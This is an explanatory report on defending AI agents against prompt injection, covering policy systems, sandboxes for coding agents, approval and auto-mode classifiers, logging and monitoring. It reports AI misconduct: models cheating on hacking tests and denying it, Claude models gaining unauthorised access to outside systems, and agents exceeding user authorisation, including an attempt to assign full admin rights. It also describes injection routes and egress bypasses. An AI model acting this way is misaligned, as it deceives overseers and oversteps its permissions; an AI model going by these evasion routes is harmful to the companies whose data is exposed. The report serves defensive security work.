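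On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

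### Does Progent hold against an attacker who adapts?

Adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published filters researchers have tried them on. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tried one on Progent. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit it. The table shows averages over three runs.

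| Task area | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was small. It used eight user tasks in each area and one agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is far weaker than the models companies now buy. In the Slack tests, which paired eight tasks with five attack goals, making the attack adaptive lowered the number of successful attacks from about four per run to about two. The office tasks didn't test Progent, because the model ignored the injections even without it.

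The adaptive attack may also have been weak. It did worse than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try the obvious way around Progent, an attack that relies only on permitted tools. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle, though they describe the weaknesses of their test fully.

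Other adaptive tests support the same conclusion. In Shi and colleagues' own tests of Progent, three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that Progent remained effective on GPT-4o mini, while four other defences that had stopped the standard attacks did not. Progent is therefore probably harder to defeat than a filter, but these results don't show how it would fare against a skilled person who had weeks to study one company's rules.

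### How much useful work is lost

CaMeL lowers the share of tasks that agents complete, and later tests found a larger drop than early ones. In early results with OpenAI's o3 model, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Peters-Gill and colleagues later ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

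Most of the failures arose because the planning model had to fix its plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can call another tool, whereas CaMeL can only follow the paths already in its program. In some tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program carried on with the wrong data because the model that wrote it never saw the substitution. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so someone has to document the tools first.

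*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports an even less favourable trade-off between security and task completion. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The attacks were also not tailored to evade PromptArmor.

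For FIDES, Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Task area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The FIDES paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. A buyer would more naturally compare it with an unprotected agent, and FIDES's average completion rate is 50%, against about 84% for that agent. A stronger model also helped here, as FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker model.

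These designs also use more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent for a typical AgentDojo task. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model reassessed the rules as the agent worked. A company can probably afford this for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that sorts thousands of routine emails.

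### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL can enforce a policy exactly, but the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. Willison says that security settings which depend on end users' judgement make him "deeply nervous", since he finds such settings hard himself after two decades of work on application security.

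Progent has a model do most of this work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules. People make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and hostile text in a tool result may lead the model to loosen them. The approval requirement is meant to catch such changes, but security may then depend on a tired user again.

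The most workable answer is for a company's security team to write a few fixed rules and leave the details to the model. Progent allows this, and neither the model nor the user can override those rules. For an office assistant, one rule might forbid emailing an internal file outside the company unless a second person approves it. This rule would have caught the altered address in Bob's meeting notes, whatever the model had written, if the attacker's address was outside the company.

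### When the user leaves the task open

Some requests, such as completing the to-do list in a shared file, can't be planned in advance because the user wants the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers present secure designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider this trade worthwhile, but it removes much of what makes agents attractive.

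How much a company would lose depends on its work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the data contains. The steps depended on the data in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these on purpose, because it treats both honest and forged bills as untrusted text containing a payment request.

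Ma and colleagues found that attacks on unprotected agents succeed much more often when the request is open, meaning that the user names no action and defers to whatever the content says. The tasks that these designs handle worst are therefore among those that most need protection. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, and the usual answer is still to ask the user to approve each action. A company can avoid part of the problem by asking the agent to do less. For example, an agent can list the bills in a folder without having any power to pay them, and a person can then choose which ones to pay.

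### Are these designs in products?

It is unclear how many commercial agents track data the way CaMeL and FIDES do. The published results come from simulated offices, banks and factories, so they can't show how often the policies would interrupt real employees or how much work maintaining the policies would take.

Progent is the easiest of the three to adopt. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter, and FIDES requires them to adopt its planning software. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. Attack success rates fell to around 1% in each case. For OpenHands, they placed Progent between the agent and its outside services. This required no changes to the agent, but Progent can't control the agent's built-in tools from that position.

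Narisetty and colleagues conclude that adding such controls to existing agents is a solved problem, at least in prototype. That conclusion is too optimistic for a company that rents an office assistant in a vendor's cloud, because the company depends on the controls the vendor offers. It can still ask the vendor whether the assistant checks where a recipient's address came from before sending a file.

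## How are agents that read untrusted code contained?

Vendors contain coding agents by running their commands, and sometimes the whole agent, in a sandbox that limits which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. The operating system or a separate virtual machine enforces these limits rather than the model, so they hold even when the model follows a planted instruction. But a sandbox doesn't protect against attacks through routes it leaves open. Anthropic has published several of its own failures, and in two of them the data left through a permitted route.

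### Why coding agents are a special case

The manager's email assistant reads strangers' messages, but it can do only what its few tools allow. A coding agent usually has a shell, which lets it run almost any program on the computer with the developer's permissions. A single command can read stored passwords, install software, rewrite a project's history or contact an outside server.

The agent also reads a great deal of text that strangers may have written. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, list five routes by which such text reaches the model:

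- the README file that introduces a project
- instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads automatically
- skill files, which hold reusable instructions for particular jobs
- comments in the source code
- the output of commands, including test results

Anyone who contributes to the project can try to plant text in these places, and test output can also include text from software packages the project depends on. Instruction files are especially hard to filter because the agent is supposed to obey what they say about how to build the project and which conventions to follow.

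*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether instruction files request unnecessary permissions. The software removes one of the permissions a file requests and has the agent repeat the task. If the result still passes the project's tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the software flags the file. It flagged all 314 files containing known attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file. The attacks came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to get past this check.

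The danger also depends on the job the developer gives the agent. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing code in 20 real projects and gave OpenAI's Codex one of four jobs in each. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had placed on the machine reached a server standing in for the attacker's. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when Codex was asked to run the project's tests, 24.9% when asked to set the project up, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug.

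Agents often read the poisoned file and carried on. When agents had read the file, they warned the user or refused in 35.7% of setup jobs but only 11.3% of test jobs. Zhu and colleagues think that agents treat a setup file as something to check and a test file as something to run. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after the code had run.

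Many of these attacks can work without persuading the model. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have run the attacker's code. Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps little when the user has asked it to run the file that contains the attack. Zhu and colleagues let the agents do everything without approval, so their figures show what can happen when an agent isn't contained.

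### Three places to run an agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares the containment methods used in three of the company's products. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox products are too poorly documented to trust, praised it as a thorough overview.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the user must judge | What the customer's security team can't see |
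|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers (code that Claude runs in claude.ai) | Files in that session and any services the user has connected | No individual commands | Everything inside the container, since it runs on Anthropic's computers |
| Sandbox on the developer's machine (Claude Code) | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and approved network addresses | Requests to go beyond those limits | Little, since commands run as ordinary programs on the company's own computer |
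| Virtual machine on the user's computer (Claude Cowork) | Folders the user shares and any services the user has connected | Which folders and services to share | Live activity inside the virtual machine |

Anthropic discusses lost visibility only for the virtual machine. The other two entries in that column follow from where the code runs.

A container is an isolated compartment with its own files, and claude.ai discards it when the session ends. Code in the container can't touch the user's computer, so this is the safest of these arrangements for the user but the least useful to a developer whose project is on that computer. Anthropic worried mainly about an older problem here, keeping customers' sessions separate from one another and from its own servers.

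Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users soon tired of approving requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks the network unless someone allows an address. Commands within those limits no longer needed approval, and permission requests fell by 84%. Users must understand shell commands to judge the remaining requests, and a program outside the sandbox decides whether a command has to run inside it. A persuasive injection or a careless click can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

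Anthropic designed Cowork for office workers and didn't expect them to judge shell commands. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a temporary credential that can be cancelled separately. The user can share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. An agent controlled by an injection can still damage or misuse files in the shared folders.

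The first version of Cowork kept the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside but kept the code the agent runs inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the locally installed tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal effect on security, which is probably right for code the agent writes. But a tool server outside the virtual machine has whatever access the user's computer gives it, so administrators need to choose those servers as carefully as any other software they install.

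### What the default settings leave open

Many users never change the default settings, so the defaults may matter more than the strictest settings available. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation, while OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox as on by default.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
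| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | No approved addresses at first, and a new one needs a decision | Off, and using it needs approval |
| The agent's own settings files in the project | Sandboxed commands can't change them | Read-only |

With the sandbox off, Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a command that could change something, so containment depends on the developer's judgement. Even when on, the sandbox has gaps. It covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools or the tool servers the agent starts. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without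 the sandbox unless someone has set it to stop. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem.

A company can close most of these gaps with settings that Anthropic provides. Some make the sandbox compulsory, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and prevent the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it. Others hide chosen password files or refuse unlisted addresses without asking the developer. A security team that allows Claude Code on company machines should set these centrally, because otherwise each developer has to find them.

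Codex has safer default settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that test runners and package installers inherit the limits of the command that started them, so a poisoned test couldn't contact an outside server unless someone had allowed network access. Codex's defaults would therefore probably have stopped most of the thefts that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to show the agent a page prepared for the attack. However, Codex doesn't export records of its activity until someone turns that on.

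The cloud version of Codex removes a project's stored secrets before the agent starts, so they are gone by the time it reads untrusted text. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run first with full internet access, and the agent then starts with its access off by default. In the GitHub cases disclosed in April 2026, this order would have left the agents with much less to leak. It doesn't protect the setup phase, when a malicious software package could run while both the secrets and the network are available.

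For agents that work unattended, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole of Claude Code, not just its shell commands, inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same limits to every part of it. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most work to set up. Claude Code itself can enforce only its built-in command sandbox, so a company that wants every developer to use a container has to block other installations through its own device management.

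### How containment has failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code shows a prompt about whether to trust the folder. It had been reading the project's settings before showing this prompt, and those settings could include commands that run automatically. A developer who only wanted to inspect a stranger's proposed change could therefore run the stranger's code by opening the project. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read the project's settings only after the user has accepted the folder.

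Those failures did not involve the model, so neither training nor a filter for injected text could have prevented them. The fix does little to protect users who trust every folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's own staff persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared request into Claude Code. The request looked like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same request 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

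Those runs all used the same text, so 96% is not a general success rate for such attacks. They show a limit of defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's request, because the user had unknowingly asked for the theft. Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have done the same if given those instructions. It concludes that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have helped, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the transfer.

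Claude Code's current defaults would provide only part of that protection, even with the sandbox on. Sandboxed commands can still read credential files unless someone has listed those files as off limits. The sandbox blocks new network addresses, but in manual mode Claude Code asks the user whether to allow them, and in this exercise the user had already accepted the attacker's story. A setting that blocks unlisted addresses without asking would be safer.

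After the exercise, staff shared the working request in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. Security teams that keep samples of real attacks will need to store them where their own agents won't read them.

An outside researcher reported the failure with the most widely applicable lesson. Cowork allowed its virtual machine to contact Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work. A malicious file in a shared folder got Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control, which decides where data may go, allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was approved.

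Anthropic fixed this with a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that session's own credential. The checkpoint has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

Anthropic also concludes from its failures that the parts a company builds for itself are the ones to worry about. The standard software underneath its sandboxes held, while its own egress filter failed. This conclusion is plausible because attackers have been testing the standard parts for much longer, but well-tested parts can't make up for a badly drawn boundary. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that researchers had found ways across the boundaries of four other coding tools, and that three vendors had issued patches.

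### What an approved address allows

Anthropic used to think of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now calls such a list a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function available there. If a site lets users download software and upload files, an agent that only needs to download can also upload.

The same problem arose outside Cowork. Data left through Microsoft Teams in EchoLeak and through GitHub itself in the GitHub cases, and OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages through a store of software packages. Each address was on the list of allowed addresses for a good reason, but somebody or something used a function that the list's owner hadn't considered.

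A company reviewing its list of allowed addresses should therefore check whether an outsider could receive data at each one. Any site where strangers can open accounts and store files is likely to allow this. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, yet many developers can't work without GitHub. Anthropic's built-in filter also checks only the requested site's name and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload.

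A company can approve some requests to a site without approving all of them. OpenAI advises users of its cloud agent to limit the types of request as well as the domains. Blocking uploads helps, but an agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests. Tying requests to a particular account, as Anthropic did, is more precise, but it works only where the company can inspect the traffic and knows which account is its own.

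Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. An attacker who injects instructions then can't steal the credential, but can still misuse the access it gives at that address. A key that can only read one project is therefore safer than one that can change every project.

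### Permissions fixed before the agent reads the code

A sandbox usually applies one set of limits to a whole session, even if several agents share the work. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev built CapScope, a research system presented at a workshop in October 2026, to give each agent only the permissions that its own part of the task needs. Nothing the agents read later can add to their combined permissions.

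Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, and a coordinating agent sends one agent to run the tests and another to edit the source code. If the test output contains a planted instruction to change an ordinary source file, the agent running the tests may well try to follow it. A policy for the whole task would allow the change, because the fix requires editing source files. CapScope lets only the editing agent edit those files, so the attempt fails.

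The system works in this order:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary software checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed ceiling on permissions for the whole task. It stores the ceiling outside the text that the models process.
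3. When the coordinating agent hands over part of the task, it requests permissions for the agent that will do it. The software grants only those that fall under the ceiling.
4. Each time an agent proposes an action, the software checks it against that agent's own permissions and blocks it if none applies.

Each permission is a pair (e, φ). The first part, e, is a type of action: reading, writing or running a command. The second, φ, is a test of the details, such as whether a file lies in a particular folder. The software allows an action of type t with details a only if the agent holds some permission for which

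t = e and φ(a) is true

A permission (e, φ′) falls under the ceiling if the ceiling contains a permission (e, φ) where φ(a) is true whenever φ′(a) is. For example, permission to edit one file in a folder falls under permission to edit the whole folder, but not the other way round. None of these checks tests whether text looks hostile.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed an injection in each of the five routes in turn and ran each combination of project and route three times, giving 75 runs for each way of setting permissions.

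| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used actions that would be normal in some other task. Writing a policy for the task helped, but CapScope's separate permissions for each agent helped most. CapScope did not make the model itself harder to fool. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the permission check stopped most of those attempts.

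All three successful attacks came through the instruction file. The coordinating agent normally reads that file, and the file's text can influence the subtask it writes for another agent or the permissions it requests. A permission can also be broader than the subtask needs. In both cases the attacker's action must stay within the ceiling, so CapScope limits this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it.

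Repairs succeeded only slightly less often than with no restrictions. Two of CapScope's seven failures occurred because the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, the agent running the tests worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached an agent that could make it. The last three had working code but ran out of time. The average run also took more than twice as long, which may bother developers more than the failures. A few runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised that average, and the median was 208 seconds. Much of the extra time seems to have come from agents retrying blocked actions, which a person watching could have cut short.

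The test was small, used one inexpensive model (Qwen3.5-flash), and didn't adapt its attacks to the defence. On four of the routes, no attack on CapScope succeeded in 15 runs each, but a route with a true success rate of 18% would still show no successes in 15 runs about one time in 20. Predicting the necessary permissions is also easier for a single bug than for a month's work on a large program. The initial model call does receive file names, which a stranger may have chosen, and Bouras and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could use them.

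CapScope doesn't replace a sandbox. An agent with permission to run the tests can run whatever code a stranger has put in them, and CapScope doesn't control what that code does next. Attacks of this kind succeeded most often in Zhu and colleagues' study. Some permitted commands can also read files outside the folders assigned to an agent. A company that adopted such a system would still need to run its agents in an environment that contains no valuable credentials and can connect to very few approved addresses.

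## What does oversight of a running agent consist of, and does it work?

Oversight of running agents means knowing which agents a company has, checking and recording what they do, and being able to stop them. It works best when software can block a harmful action before it happens, and much less well when people have to approve every step or find the problem in the records afterwards.

Suppose the fake supplier's message has fooled the manager's email assistant, which now tries to forward confidential messages to an outsider. The table lists the controls in the order they would apply to this action.

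| Control | What it can prevent | What it can only reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Nothing directly, but the other controls can't cover an unknown agent | Who is responsible for the assistant |
| Separate identity and short-lived credentials | Access to anything outside the assistant's permissions, and any access after the credentials expire | Whether the assistant or the manager forwarded the messages |
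| Gateway for tool calls | The forwarding, if a rule forbids it | Harmful calls that the rules allowed |
| Approval | The forwarding, if the reviewer refuses | Who or what approved it |
| Logs | Nothing | What the assistant sent, when and to whom |
| Monitoring | Later steps, if the response is fast enough | Steps that came before the alert |
| Stopping the agent and revoking its access | Further actions | Nothing, and it can't recall a sent message |

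### Knowing which agent is acting

According to ai-era.pages.dev's summary of Gartner's guide to guardian agents, a company's inventory of agents should name an owner for each one and map the systems it connects to. The inventory should also include agents that employees have set up without telling anyone. Asking departments to list their agents will miss these, but the company may be able to find them in its login and network records.

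Each agent also needs an identity, meaning an account or credential of its own. If the assistant logs in as the manager, the mail server's records will show that the manager forwarded the messages. If the assistant has its own identity, investigators can tell the two apart, and the company can cancel the assistant's access without locking the manager out. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own credential, but it hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions. It thinks the answer may be a mixture.

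Short-lived credentials, such as those that expire within an hour, limit what a thief can do with them because they soon stop working. They do little against a hijacked agent, which can forward a mailbox in seconds while its credential is still valid.

The assistant's tool calls then pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against fixed rules. The gateway could block the forwarding because the recipient is outside the company. It can also inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it. This is useful for tools that run on someone else's servers, because the tool's owner can change its behaviour after the company has approved it.

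A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, and strict rules get in the way of legitimate work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the security settings of 40 coding agents and tested six of them. Blocking one tool could leave the same action possible through another. Cutting off the network lowered the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. About half of the protections confirmed in the study were off by default.

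### Why people approve almost everything

If the rules don't settle whether an action may go ahead, someone has to decide. Claude Code originally left this to its users, who approved about 93% of its requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, meaning that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each one.

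Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

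That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved the command, since about five in six did so even early in a session. Developers working on their own code have more to lose than the testers and may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the result is so poor that a company shouldn't rely on routine approval requests to stop an attack.

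By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In tests by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, switching on automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. The tests compared software settings, so they don't show how many attacks a tired developer would have let through.

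Asking less often should help. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, so a developer who used to see 100 a day would see 16. People also seem to take some questions more seriously than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual requests, though rejecting a plan may only mean the user wants the work done differently. For the email assistant, a company could drop approval for reading and drafting but keep it for mail that leaves the company, and show the recipient and attached files on the approval screen.

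### Letting another model approve

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review and undo.
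2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on other actions, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends.

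The second look reduces interruptions but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while auto mode's full process blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check missed 6.6% of these and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 actions, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

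In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

An independent benchmark called AmPermBench tests this weakness with 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of a project. The instructions often leave it unclear which items the user means. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because over a third of all actions in the test were file edits that the classifier doesn't review.

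Auto mode's catch rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how obvious the danger is. It was 89% for the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 83% for the real overeager actions and 19% for the deliberately ambiguous ones. Machine Heart doesn't report how people did on the ambiguous tasks, and they might have done no better. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, finds that checkers do better when the limits of the user's authorisation are explicit, so users can probably help the checker by naming the branches they want deleted.

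For obvious dangers, auto mode did far better than the testers. Of 1,053 commands, it blocked 937, including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six that it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also reports that when one of its staff asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is good advice if the reviewer has time to look properly and isn't also answering dozens of routine requests.

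### What the final answer leaves out

The hijacked assistant writes the summary, so if the forwarding gets past every check, a manager who reads only that summary may never notice, as with the missed deadline. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent may even invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

Asking the agent directly isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on hacking tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

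A better approach is to have ordinary software list the agent's consequential actions at the end of each task. The manager would probably notice "forwarded 14 messages to an outside address" in a list of three items, but not in a log of several hundred tool calls.

### What logs can and can't reveal

Investigators still need the full log to find out what an agent did. But Anthropic points out that after a hijacked agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To see that something was wrong, investigators also need the user's request and preferably the text the agent had read.

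Finding the right record can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the January evidence before anyone looked for it.

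### Watching an agent while it runs

Monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that a person or program can step in. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests and added live monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming them.

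Monitoring prevents harm only if the response is fast enough. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds will make 120 calls in the ten minutes a security team might take to read an alert and decide what to do. For actions such as sending out company files, the monitor should therefore be able to pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether it may continue.

Some users already prefer watching the agent to approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can work for an expert with one agent, but it is much harder for someone running ten at once, or for an office worker who can't tell from a command what the agent is doing.

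Isolation can also prevent a company from monitoring an agent. Many companies install endpoint security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. This software can detect the virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork from the rest of the computer, but it can't look inside, so the security team can't see what the agent does there. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

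Removing the virtual machine would make the agent visible but expose the rest of the computer, which is usually worse. A company can instead monitor the connections between the virtual machine and everything else, including shared folders and network traffic. These records may show that a file has left, but not what led the agent to send it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI laboratories tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Cowork shows how better containment can make detection harder.

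### Stopping an agent completely

To stop the email assistant, a security team has to end its session, revoke its credentials, and cancel any scheduled jobs or other agents it has started. If the team only ends the session, a scheduled job could restart the assistant an hour later with the same access.

Restarting the assistant also carries a risk if it keeps a memory between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection stored there will load again each time the agent starts, so the team should inspect or clear the memory before restarting it. Stopping an agent can't undo what it has already done, so for payments and outgoing confidential files, a check before the action is more useful than a fast way to stop the agent afterwards.

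### Can one AI agent supervise another?

Guardian agents combine several of these controls in one product. Gartner describes three types, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are worried about agentic AI security risks*. Reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track what agents do so that people can follow it, and protectors can block actions or change permissions while an agent is running. Only a protector could by itself stop the assistant's forwarding. In its 2026 guide, Gartner applies the term "guardian agent" only to products that can both monitor a running agent and enforce rules on it.

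Gartner recommends that guardian agents generally use the cheapest type of check first. A fixed rule might block mail to an unknown address. If no rule applies, a statistical check might flag an assistant that normally forwards no messages but has tried to forward 14. A language model then reviews the unclear cases. When the stakes are high or the context is complicated, Gartner advises using the language model from the start.

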